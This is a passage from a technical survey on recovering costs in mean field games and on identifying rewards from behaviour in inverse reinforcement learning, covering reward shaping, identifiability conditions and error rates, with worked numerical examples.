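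A cost-to-go is harder to observe than behaviour. The agents' steering at time 0 reveals only its gradient, which determines J only up to a constant. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (2026) criticises earlier work for often assuming direct access to the value function. It studies games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the mean and covariance fully describe the crowd, and uses their paths over time as data.

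The observer needs many starting distributions because each one yields a single function of x, while there are many unknown functions. Liu and colleagues expand the running cost in powers of the density,

F(x, ρ) = F₁(x)ρ + ½F₂(x)ρ² + …,

and do the same for G. For a very thin crowd, only F₁ and G₁ matter. The density then obeys the ordinary heat equation, and J satisfies

−∂J/∂t − ΔJ = F₁ρ, with J = G₁ρ at time T.

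They test these equations with a starting density made of a wave plus a constant that keeps the density positive. Each test gives a weighted sum of one Fourier coefficient of F₁ and the same coefficient of G₁. The weights depend on how the frequency of that coefficient splits between the wave in the crowd and the wave in the response. Frequency 3, for example, can split as 1 + 2 or as 4 − 1. These splits give two different equations, which together determine the two unknown coefficients. Mixtures of several small crowds then give F₂ and G₂, and so on through all the powers.

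The method requires F and G to be analytic in the density, so that their values in thin crowds determine their values in dense ones. This rules out a cost that is zero up to some critical density and rises above it, because an observer of thin crowds could not detect the threshold.

Here too, the recovery can be unstable even though it is unique. Suppose the region is a ring of length 1 and the crowd is thin and uniform. Under the heat equation, the slowest-decaying wave in G₁ then reaches time 0 multiplied by e^(−4π²T). This factor is 0.67 at T = 0.01 but about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ at T = 1.

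### Measurements around a region

Other papers place the observer at a boundary in space as well as in time. In *On an Inverse Boundary Problem for Mean Field Games*, Liu and Zhang (2022) consider a region inside a larger one. They prove that the running cost inside the smaller region is determined by J and ρ on its walls at all times, J inside it at the start, and ρ inside it at the end, again measured for all smooth starting distributions. They expand around a uniform crowd rather than an empty region, which they consider physically unrealistic because the agents have to be somewhere. Any change to the starting density must then add up to zero, which leaves the observer with fewer tests, but the unobserved space outside the smaller region gives enough freedom to make up for this. The theorem also requires a known terminal cost and an analytic running cost that is zero at the uniform density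 and increases with density there.

A monograph by Liu, Lo and Zhang (2025), also called *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games*, collects and extends these results. One theorem recovers the cost of effort, which the observer in the previous section had to assume. This cost is now |u|²/(2κ(x)), where κ is an unknown function and a larger κ(x) lowers the cost of steering at x. The observer varies the terminal cost as well as the starting distribution, and measures J on the walls at all times and throughout the region at the start. The proof first considers an empty region and two small terminal costs. The response to both together differs from the sum of the separate responses by an amount that determines κ. Tests with a crowd then determine F. A similar theorem covers agents that respond to distant parts of the crowd, with F(x, ρ) = ∫K(x, y)ρ(y)dy, if K is smooth and its integral over y is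 zero.

An observer who can measure only at the boundary learns less. In *Decoding a mean field game by the Cauchy data*, Liu, Lo and Zhang (2024) let a crowd settle and then disturb it slightly at the boundary. In the time-dependent case they recover the terminal cost and the second-order and higher terms of the running cost, but they must know the first-order response to crowding in advance. They also note that existing stability results need measurements inside the region at the initial and final times.

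### Costs that do not depend on the crowd

In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues assume that F and G vanish when the density is zero. This excludes any cost that belongs to a place regardless of who else is there, such as the state cost f in the exit model. They give an example in one dimension to show why. Set G = 0 and consider two running costs, for j = 1 and j = 2:

Fⱼ = −jx(2t − T) + ½j²t²(t − T)².

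The cost-to-go is jxt(t − T), which is zero at the start and at the deadline, so J(x, 0) is the same for both costs and for every starting distribution. Between those times, the agents steer at jt(T − t), so those with j = 2 steer twice as fast as those with j = 1. More generally, for any smooth function that agrees with the true J at times 0 and T, the first equilibrium equation gives a running cost that produces it. Varying the crowd's distribution does not help identify the cost, because agents that ignore the crowd have the same cost-to-go whatever that distribution is.

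Liu and colleagues also claim that two running costs that do not change with time can produce the same data when G is the same for both. Their proof does not establish this, because the cost it constructs for the first agent still changes with time. If G is unknown too, a simple example is a constant running cost c for every agent, with G = −cT. J(x, 0) is then zero for every c, although the choice of c never affects behaviour.

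In their monograph, Liu and colleagues state that, for agents in a steady state, boundary data cannot determine a pure source term, a part of F that depends on x alone. They call this relatively well known and do not prove it. The linear equation −J'' = s(x) on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a simple example. The source s = 6x² − 6x + 1 produces J = −½x²(1 − x)², whose value and slope are zero at both ends, so measuring them there cannot distinguish this source from no source. This example does not prove the claim for the steady-state game, which contains the extra term ½|∇J|².

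The exit model recovers this kind of crowd-independent cost because its observer varies the time cost instead of the crowd. After the logarithmic substitution, f is multiplied by ψ. Each new time cost changes ψ, which changes how much weight f gets at each depth. Changing the starting distribution doesn't change ψ when agents ignore one another.

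## Why one policy fits many reward functions

The cost could be recovered uniquely for the agent in the well and the agent at the exit because it was the sum of a known term for effort and an unknown term for position. The reward in a general Markov decision process need not split this way. It can assign any number to any action in any state, so many rewards fit the same policy, even when the observer knows that policy exactly.

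### What a perfect maximiser reveals

Suppose first that the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and that the agent always takes a best action. Write P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's own policy, and P_a for the matrix that applies if it takes action a everywhere. The values of the states under the policy are then (I − γP_π)^(−1)R. Ng and Russell's condition from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, in the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is that the policy is optimal exactly when

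(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0 for every action a,

with the inequality holding in every state. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does, so the condition compares only where the actions lead. No action may lead to states that are worth more, on average, than those to which the agent's own action leads.

An agent can move between any of three rooms, A, B and C, or stay where it is. It always goes to C and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the value of C is 10R(C) and the value of A is R(A) + 9R(C), so C is worth at least as much as A exactly when R(C) ≥ R(A). The same holds for B. A complete record of the policy therefore shows only that R(C) ≥ R(A) and R(C) ≥ R(B), not whether the agent prefers A or B. Rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 for A, B and C fit the policy, and so do 0.9, 0 and 1. If someone locks C while the agent is outside it, the agent will settle in B under the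 first set of rewards and in A under the second.

A constant reward also fits any behaviour of a perfect maximiser, and watching the agent in more environments cannot rule it out. Amin and Singh note that a method guaranteed to recognise an agent with a constant reward must fail on some other agents, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may happen to behave like any of them. They therefore require a method to give the right answer only when the true reward is not constant.

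Some of the remaining ambiguity is only a matter of units. Multiplying R by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change how a perfect maximiser behaves in any environment, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same incentives as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh prove that, for rewards that depend only on the state, only these changes preserve behaviour in every environment. The choice between A and B in the example, however, involves a real difference in incentives, which the observer missed because the agent never had to make that choice.

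The ambiguity grows when the reward may also depend on the action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every reward that fits a perfect maximiser whose best actions the observer knows in each state. Averaged over the next state, these rewards are

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) v(s') − g(s, a).

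Here v can be any function of the state, and g(s, a) is the loss from choosing a, which is zero for the best actions and can be any positive number for the others. With n states, k actions and one best action per state, there are n free values and n(k − 1) free losses. That makes nk free numbers, as many as the reward has, so the policy excludes many rewards but the set that remains has the same dimension as the set of all rewards.

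Ng and Russell dealt with this ambiguity by choosing one reward heuristically. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli write in *Offline Inverse RL* that researchers have more recently reframed the task as estimating the whole set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour, which postpones the choice.

### All the rewards that fit an entropy-regularised agent

The choice frequencies of an entropy-regularised agent remove the freedom in the losses, but v stays free. Cao and colleagues proved that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and for any function v, exactly one reward makes π the agent's policy and v its value function:

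r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) v(s').

The loss g has become −λ log π(a | s), which the observer knows.

The proof starts from a property of the softmax rule. In state s, the agent chooses its probabilities to maximise the average of Q(s, a) − λ log π(a | s), which is the value of an action plus its share of the entropy bonus. Under the softmax rule this quantity is the same for every action, so it equals the value of the state:

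v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ), summed over all actions b,

λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − v(s).

Suppose a reward r produces the policy π and the value function v. Then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) v(s'). Solving for r gives r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) v(s'), so no other reward produces both π and v.

We still have to check that the reward in the formula does produce v and π. Let w be its true value function and let h(s) = (w(s) − v(s))/λ. Putting the formula into the equation for the value of a state gives

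exp(h(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ Σ P(s' | s, a) h(s')).

The right-hand side is an average of terms, none of which exceeds exp(γ max h). In the state where h is largest, this gives max h ≤ γ max h, and since γ < 1, the maximum cannot be positive. By the same argument in the state where h is smallest, the minimum cannot be negative. So h is zero everywhere, w equals v, and the softmax rule gives back π.

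Counting the unknowns gives the same result. A robot with 100 states and five actions has 500 unknown rewards. Its policy supplies 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining 100 degrees of freedom are the values v(s), one for each state. One of these is harmless, since raising v by the same amount c everywhere adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. The other 99 can change the behaviour the reward predicts in other environments.

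The policy does determine the difference between two actions in the same state:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ log [π(a | s)/π(b | s)].

But the policy does not determine how much of this difference the agent receives immediately and how much it expects later. If v = 0, the agent receives the whole difference immediately. The reward is then λ log π, and the driver at the junction likes left turns for their own sake.

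A constant reward no longer fits every policy, because it makes an entropy-regularised agent choose all its actions equally often. Doubling the reward now changes the policy too, by making the agent's choices less random. The observer can use this change to rule out the doubled reward only if they know λ. An observer who does not know the agent's decision rule faces further ambiguity.

Economists reached this result first. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving it in 2002 for the economic version of the softmax model.

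### Reward shaping

By the formula of Cao and colleagues, two rewards that fit the same agent differ by w(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) w(s') for some function w. This expression was already familiar from work on training programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program often learns faster if engineers add small intermediate rewards, but these can also teach it the wrong thing. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

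Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper, shows how a bonus can change it, using a row of places that leads to a goal. Each step costs 1 and the goal pays 100. If an engineer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still costs 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more than one that reaches the goal. If each step back also costs an extra 3, the round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus was added.

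The general rule is to add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for a transition from s to s', where Φ is any bounded function of the state. This is the shaping function, which the literature calls a shaping potential. Over a whole path the additions cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) point out that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal too, and trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

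If we set Φ = −w in the shaping term and average over the next state, we get the difference between two rewards in Cao and colleagues' formula. So in a single environment, shaping one reward that fits the policy produces all the others that fit it.

The two theorems still differ. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping is the only kind of addition that never worsens a perfect maximiser's behaviour, whatever the environment. Cao and colleagues fixed one environment and found every reward that fits an entropy-regularised agent there. Their formula contains that environment's transition probabilities, so two rewards that differ only by shaping there may differ by more if those probabilities change. For a perfect maximiser in one environment, shaping gives only some of the fitting rewards, because the losses can vary too.

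The 1999 proof that only shaping is safe assumed that any action might lead from any state to any other. Engineers usually know more than that. For example, they know that a robot on a grid cannot jump across the map, even if they don't know where the walls are. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove that shaping is still the only safe addition under the weaker condition that whenever a state can lead to two different states, two different actions can lead to them. They also compare shaping to a gauge transformation in physics, which changes the function physicists use to derive a system's motion without changing the motion.

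### Two rewards for one agent

The smallest example needs two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose the agent chooses both actions equally often in both states. Since log ½ = −0.693, the formula gives these rewards for two choices of v:

| State and action | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| A, move | −0.693 | −9.693 |
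| B, stay | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| B, move | −0.693 | 9.307 |

An agent with the first reward function is indifferent between staying and moving because all its rewards are equal. An agent with the second earns 9 less by moving from A than by staying, but it reaches a state worth 10, which discounting reduces to 9. In B, it earns 9 more by moving than by staying, but gives up the same discounted 9. Both agents choose at random, so no record of their behaviour in this environment can distinguish them.

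Jenner and colleagues use pairs of routes to identify what shaping cannot change. If two routes of two steps each have the same start and end, no shaping changes the difference between their total discounted rewards. Here an agent can start and end in A by staying twice or by moving twice. Under the first reward, the total for either route is −0.693 × 1.9 = −1.317. Under the second, the total for staying twice is the same, and the total for moving twice is −9.693 + 0.9 × 9.307 = −1.317.

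Now suppose the door out of B jams, so that both actions leave the agent in B. The first agent remains indifferent. The second still receives 9 more for choosing "move", and nothing offsets this because both actions now lead to the same place. It therefore chooses "move" e⁹ (about 8,100) times as often as "stay". Its behaviour also changes in A, where the door still works. Because it can now collect 9.307 repeatedly in B, the value of B rises from 10 to about 93, and in A the agent chooses "move" about 3,300 times as often as "stay".

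This happens because the second agent is rewarded for the action, whatever its result. The observer could instead have defined the reward on the transition, as −0.693 + v(s) − 0.9v(s'). A failed attempt to leave B would then earn 0.307, the same as staying, and the second agent would be as indifferent as the first. Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee applies to this version. But the observer has no reason to prefer either version based on the original behaviour, because "move" always led out of B.

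Watching the agent learn may not reveal its reward function either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that instead has the shaping function added to its initial Q-values. The two make the same updates throughout, and for a broad range of policies they behave indistinguishably. An observer would have to know the learner's initial Q-values to tell whether it received shaping rewards.

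A convention can select one reward from the family. Jenner and colleagues suggest the reward with the smallest sum of squares, which in this example is zero for every action. The convention helps measure how far apart two rewards are because it ignores differences due to shaping. Like the preference for small potentials, it provides no evidence about which candidate is the true reward.

### States and actions that leave no record

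Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the policy in every state, but a record of behaviour covers only the states the agent reaches. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, account for this and extend the result to continuous states and actions in tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. They prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution of recorded behaviour exactly when their difference is a shaping term plus a function that is zero, with probability 1, at every state and action the agent passes through. The shaping term may now use a different function of the state at each time step.

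The second part allows the observer to change the reward freely wherever the agent has no chance of going. An entropy-regularised agent never rules out an action, so when there are finitely many states and actions, this freedom covers only unreachable states. For example, a cleaning robot's behaviour on one side of a locked door fits any reward for the room on the other side. With continuous actions, the freedom also covers single points. The probability that a car's steering angle is exactly 10 degrees is zero, so adding a reward of a million at that angle alone would not change the car's behaviour.

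The locked room is the more serious case. If someone opens the door, the robot's behaviour in the new room will depend on rewards that the record did not constrain. The observer can at least tell where the record has gaps. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for bounded rewards, the environment alone determines which events have probability zero.

A perfect maximiser's behaviour leaves more of the reward function undetermined, because the agent also avoids places it could reach. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those places can vary greatly, but not without limit. A driver who never crosses a certain bridge may dislike the far side slightly or intensely, but she cannot like it enough to make crossing worthwhile.

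### Which conclusions survive

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether the ambiguity matters. A conclusion is safe if every reward function that fits the data leads to it.

If an entropy-regularised agent's environment does not change, all the reward functions that fit its behaviour make the same predictions about what it will do. They also give the same value for how much reward the agent would lose by following another policy from the same starting state, because shaping changes both policies' totals by the same amount. The observer can therefore work out the best policy for an agent that makes no random choices, and how much reward the agent would lose by each departure from it.

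The response to a known bonus is also safe to predict, as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose someone pays the agent in the two-state example an extra 1 whenever it stays in A. Under either reward in the table, the agent is then predicted to stay in A 84% of the time and move out of B 67% of the time. Adding the same bonus to both rewards doesn't change the difference between them, so that difference is still pure shaping. Kalouptsidi and co-workers identified this as one of the safe changes.

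An observer cannot recover comparisons between states from the agent's behaviour. Excluding entropy bonuses, every policy that starts in A earns a total of −6.93 under both rewards. A policy that starts in B earns −6.93 under the first reward and 3.07 under the second. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent would prefer to start in B rather than A, however many times the agent enters and leaves B.

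Predictions for a different discount factor also fail. If the agent stopped caring about the future (γ = 0), the first reward would leave it indifferent in A, while the second would make it prefer "stay" by about 8,100 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when transition probabilities change, the ambiguity can be almost total if rewards may depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 0 for either state has the same average as a reward of 1,000 for one and −1,000 for the other, so the agent behaves identically under both. If the probabilities shift to 51% and 49%, the average stays at 0 under the first reward but rises to 20 under the second. Other pairs of equal and opposite rewards could produce any other average. The theorem extends this to every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. Whatever new average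 rewards the observer chooses for them, some reward function that fits the old behaviour will produce those averages.

This result requires a reward that varies with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the averages cannot shift in this way, but the free function v remains and can still do a lot of damage, as in the jammed door example. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward with a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can determine v up to a constant.

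## Conditions that make the reward unique

Behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to one free number for each state, the value v(s). The observer can remove this freedom by collecting more data, for example in a second environment, or by assuming more about the reward, for example that it depends only on the state. Most of the theorems concern entropy-regularised agents and assume that the observer knows the exact policies, the transition probabilities, the discount factors and the temperature.

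### A second environment

Suppose two agents share a reward r and have the same states and actions to choose from, but face different transition probabilities, P₁ and P₂, or have different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂. Their policies are π₁ and π₂, and their value functions are v₁ and v₂. The one-environment formula expresses r through π₁ and v₁, and again through π₂ and v₂. Setting the two expressions equal eliminates r:

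λ log [π₁(a | s)/π₂(a | s)] = v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s' | s, a) v₂(s') − v₁(s) + γ₁ Σ P₁(s' | s, a) v₁(s').

The observer knows the left-hand side. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for 2n unknown values. One freedom always remains, the constant that can be added to every reward. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if there is no other freedom, which means that

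w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s' | s, a) w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s' | s, a) w₂(s') for all s and a

holds only for constant functions w₁ and w₂. Their theorem says that in such a pair of environments, at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant.

The two-state agent shows how this works. With the door out of B jammed, the agent's choice in B depends only on the immediate rewards:

log [π₂(move | B)/π₂(stay | B)] = r(B, move) − r(B, stay) = 0.9 [v₁(B) − v₁(A)].

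If the agent still chooses both actions equally often, v₁(B) = v₁(A) and all its rewards are equal. If it chooses "move" 8,100 times as often, v₁(B) − v₁(A) is 10.

The theorem includes the words "at most" because the equations for two environments may have no solution, which lets the observer test the model. In a single environment, every softmax policy fits some reward, so behaviour can never refute the model. With two environments, 10 states and five actions, 19 free numbers have to fit 50 measured ratios. If they can't, either the agents have different rewards or the observer has assumed something false about how they choose.

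Cao and colleagues tried this on a random problem of that size. They first fitted a reward to the policy of one agent with a discount factor of 0.95, starting the fit from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost exactly but were wrong. When they added the policy of a second agent with a discount factor of 0.25, the same procedure recovered the true reward up to a constant, with small numerical errors.

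### Checking the condition

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test based on the rank of a matrix. The matrix has one row of blocks for each action a, with I − γ₁P₁ₐ on the left and I − γ₂P₂ₐ on the right. Here I is the identity matrix, and P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ contain the first and second agents' transition probabilities under action a. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. For three agents, a larger matrix of the same kind must have rank 3n − 1.

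Observing agents in three environments can identify the reward when two environments are not enough. Suppose the agent that moves between rooms A, B and C is entropy-regularised. In a second environment the door from B to A jams, so an agent in B that tries to go to A stays in B. This reveals v₁(B) − v₁(A) but gives no information about C, and the matrix has rank 4 instead of the required 5. Adding a third environment, in which the door from C to A jams, provides the missing comparison and gives the larger matrix the required rank of 8. One extra environment with both doors jammed would also have been enough.

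Random changes to an environment usually affect many states at once. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 for every pair. The rank condition also held on a grid of 100 cells where a move went to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other.

The observer can also keep the transitions fixed and change only the discount factor, which changes the weight of future rewards relative to immediate ones. If the second agent ignored the future completely, its choices would directly show the differences between the immediate rewards in each state. For two different discount factors, Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the actions distinguish all the states, meaning that for every non-constant function of the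 state, some state has two actions that lead to different expected values of that function. Cao and colleagues show that a second discount factor is always enough for a one-dimensional linear system with a quadratic reward, the setting closest to Kalman's.

### What no change of environment reveals

Some rewards cannot be recovered however many environments the observer uses. Suppose a driver gets a bonus of 5 on every sunny day. The bonus adds the same amount to her total whichever roads she takes, so it never affects her choices, in this city or in any other whose weather she cannot change. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable if the state includes an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its present value. The observer can still learn that the driver prefers the coastal road when the sun shines. Her liking for sunshine itself affects her choices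 only if she can change how much of it she gets, for example by moving to a sunnier city.

Economic models often include variables that the agent cannot control. Rolland and colleagues studied a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. The model had 400 states, and two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, below the required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital after depreciation, and investment), the same two environments determined the weights exactly. This ruled out even an unknown added constant, because no weighted sum of the three quantities is the same nonzero number everywhere.

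### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state, one environment may be enough. The immediate reward then cancels from the comparison of two actions:

λ log [π(a | s)/π(b | s)] = γ Σ [P(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, b)] v(s').

The agent's preference between a and b now depends only on where they lead. As with two discount factors, the condition for uniqueness is that the actions discriminate between all the states, which they do in the two-state example. Equal choice frequencies mean that v(A) = v(B), and the observer can discard the rival reward, which depended on the action rather than the state.

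When transitions are deterministic, Cao and colleagues link two states if the agent can move to either one from the same state. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. Suppose a ferry always goes to a certain island, passengers stay there for one time step, and there is no other way to reach it. No state offers a choice between the island and anywhere else, so the island has no links. With γ = 0.9, raising the reward for the ferry by 9 and lowering the reward for the island by 10 changes none of a passenger's decisions, so the observer cannot tell from her trips whether she values the ferry or the island.

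Assuming a state-only reward also restricts behaviour, and most policies don't fit such a reward. For the linear system with a quadratic reward and noise of constant strength, the formula of Cao and colleagues implies that a state-only reward fits only if the agent's average action completely cancels the effect of the present state on the next one. Apart from the entropy term, nothing penalises such an agent's actions, so it has no reason to approach its target gradually. An agent that steers gently towards a target must have a reward that also depends on the action, like the effort penalty in the Schrödinger model.

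### A deadline

An observer can learn more from an agent with a deadline, because the agent's policy changes as time runs out while its reward stays the same. The last decision affects only the immediate reward and any final reward. If there is no final reward, the last choice directly shows the differences between the immediate rewards in that state, which is enough to distinguish the two rewards in the two-state example.

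The last decision leaves the general level of rewards in each state unknown, and earlier decisions have to determine it. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2021) established when they do so in deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and a known final reward. For each fixed sequence of actions, they compute the expected discounted time the agent spends in each state. The reward is unique up to a constant if the sequences produce n linearly independent lists of these times, a property called full action-rank, and if the agent could be in any state when it makes its last decision. If the second condition holds but full action-rank fails, the reward is ambiguous.

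One example has three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it must return to A, and from C it must go to B. With a horizon of seven steps, no discounting and a start in A, the possible numbers of visits to A, B and C include (3, 2, 2), (3, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 0). These three vectors are linearly independent, so the reward is unique.

A deadline also solves the ferry puzzle if the rest of the map is varied enough. An agent who boards at the last possible moment gets the ride but no time on the island, so her willingness to board then shows how much she likes the ride.

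But a deadline does not help when the states come in a fixed cycle. Suppose a worker spends every day in one of several offices and every evening in one of several restaurants. All runs of the same length contain the same evenings at the same times, so a bonus for every evening changes none of her choices. The observer can learn which restaurants she prefers but never whether she prefers evenings to days. Cao and colleagues use a periodic chain of this kind to prove that recovering the reward requires some long enough horizon at which the last decision can fall in any state.

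The observer needs more data to get the extra information. One long run is enough for an agent without a deadline, because its policy never changes, but a run with a deadline shows each moment only once, so the observer needs repeated runs.

### Choosing the environments for a perfect maximiser

An observer who can design the environments can measure even a perfect maximiser's preferences by watching how it acts in a series of them. Amin and Singh describe how to do this when the reward depends only on the state.

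The observer first looks for the best state. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its present state forever or switch to the other state in the pair. Each experiment eliminates half of the remaining candidates, until one is left. The observer finds the worst state by a second series of eliminations. For every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. In the room example, if the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 0.9 and 1, an agent in B is indifferent when α = 0.1. The observer finds the value of α that makes the agent indifferent in each state by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, for all the states at once.

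The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 1,024 states and an error of 0.001, 10 experiments find the best state, 10 find the worst and another 10 locate the rest. The recovered reward is unique up to scale and shift.

Few observers have that much control over the environment, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only add walls to a maze of 100 cells. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. When they inferred the rewards from behaviour in a single maze, even the best combination of 100 mazes and several settings of the method misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5. For an observer who can use several mazes, they propose choosing each one to rule out as many of the reward functions still possible as it can in the worst case. This strategy rules out nearly as much as the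 best possible one, with at most a logarithmic factor more experiments.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually add an assumption instead of an environment. They fix the reward of one action in every state, for example by assuming that a customer who buys nothing receives zero. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption and attributes it to Magnac and Thesmar. If the reward of the action a₀ is zero everywhere, the one-environment formula becomes

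v(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a₀) v(s') = −λ log π(a₀ | s).

These n equations in n unknowns always have exactly one solution because γ < 1. The values then determine the reward of every other action, with no undetermined constant.

The inferred reward depends heavily on whether the assumption is true. Suppose an observer of the two-state agent, which chooses at random, assumes that staying earns zero in both states. It then follows from the equations that moving also earns zero. But if staying in B actually earns 1, the true reward is −9 for moving from A and 10 for moving from B. An error of 1 in one assumed reward therefore produces errors of 9 and 10 in the inferred ones. This true reward is, up to a constant, the rival reward from the two-state example, so the observer won't notice the mistake until the door out of B jams.

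An error in the assumed reward for buying nothing would do no harm if it were the same in every state, since it would shift all the rewards by a constant. The economist therefore needs to know whether buying nothing is equally good in every state, which is doubtful if the customer is sometimes hungry.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general anchor, fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. This covers both fixing the reward of one action and requiring the rewards in each state to add up to zero. The paper then uses the inferred reward to plan in a new environment. Estimating the reward first and planning afterwards lets errors in the reward pass into the plan. Solving the equations for the reward and the plan together removes this effect to first order. With unlimited data the two procedures give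 the same answer, so neither can correct a false anchor.

### How errors in the data affect the reward

In practice, an observer estimates the policies from finite records, and small errors in the estimated action frequencies can cause large errors in the recovered reward. Cao and colleagues point to the singular values of the linear system, which measure how strongly different combinations of the unknowns affect the data. The smallest singular value is always zero because of the free constant. If the second smallest is tiny compared with the largest, the system is badly conditioned, and some change in the reward barely affects behaviour.

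In the two-state example, suppose the observer uses agents with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ and solves the equations for both actions in A and for staying in B. The formula for v₁(B) − v₁(A) then has γ₁ − γ₂ in its denominator. Suppose also that all the true rewards are equal, so both agents always choose at random, but the observer records the second agent as staying in A 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. With γ₁ = 0.9, this error shifts the estimate of v₁(B) − v₁(A) by 0.02 if γ₂ = 0 and by 1.1 if γ₂ = 0.89. In the second case, the observer wrongly predicts that the first agent would choose "move" 73% of the time in B if the door were jammed. An error of half a percentage point is typical after 10,000 visits to A.

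Errors in the transition probabilities can also make an ambiguous problem look solvable, because a small random error usually raises the rank of a matrix. To rule this out, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions and each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one. For five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.8ε.

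In recent work, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and prove that the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. Four times as many runs therefore halve the error. For deterministic transitions and a correct model, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds even if no weighted sum of the features explains the agent's behaviour perfectly, but the estimate then approaches the weights that fit best.

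The error in each combination of reward weights is measured by how strongly that combination affects behaviour. If one combination has a ten-thousandth of the curvature of another in the loss function, learning it to the same absolute accuracy takes about 10,000 times as many runs, and a combination with no effect on behaviour stays unknown.

The problem is harder without a short list of features. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) allow any smooth function of a continuous state. With d state dimensions and Q-values that have about β derivatives, the squared error falls at the rate N^(−2β/(2β+d)), where N is the length of the record. They also prove a lower bound of the same order. With β = 2, halving the error takes about six times as much data in one dimension and 128 times as much in ten.

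These rates apply to one reward chosen by convention, the one whose square has the smallest average over the states and actions in the agent's behaviour. Belomestny and colleagues say that this choice does not remove the underlying ambiguity. More data brings the observer closer to this chosen reward, which may be far from the agent's actual reward.

### Predicting behaviour without the full reward

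An observer who only needs to predict behaviour in one new environment does not need to identify a unique reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two observed agents leads to the right policy in a third environment exactly when watching an agent there would add no information about the reward. The observer can check this condition, too, by comparing the ranks of two matrices before anyone acts in the new environment.

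In the room example, the original environment and the one with the jammed door from B to A leave v₁(C) unknown. These two environments are still enough to predict what happens if the door from A to B jams as well, since this involves only the comparison of A and B, but not what happens if the door from C to A jams.

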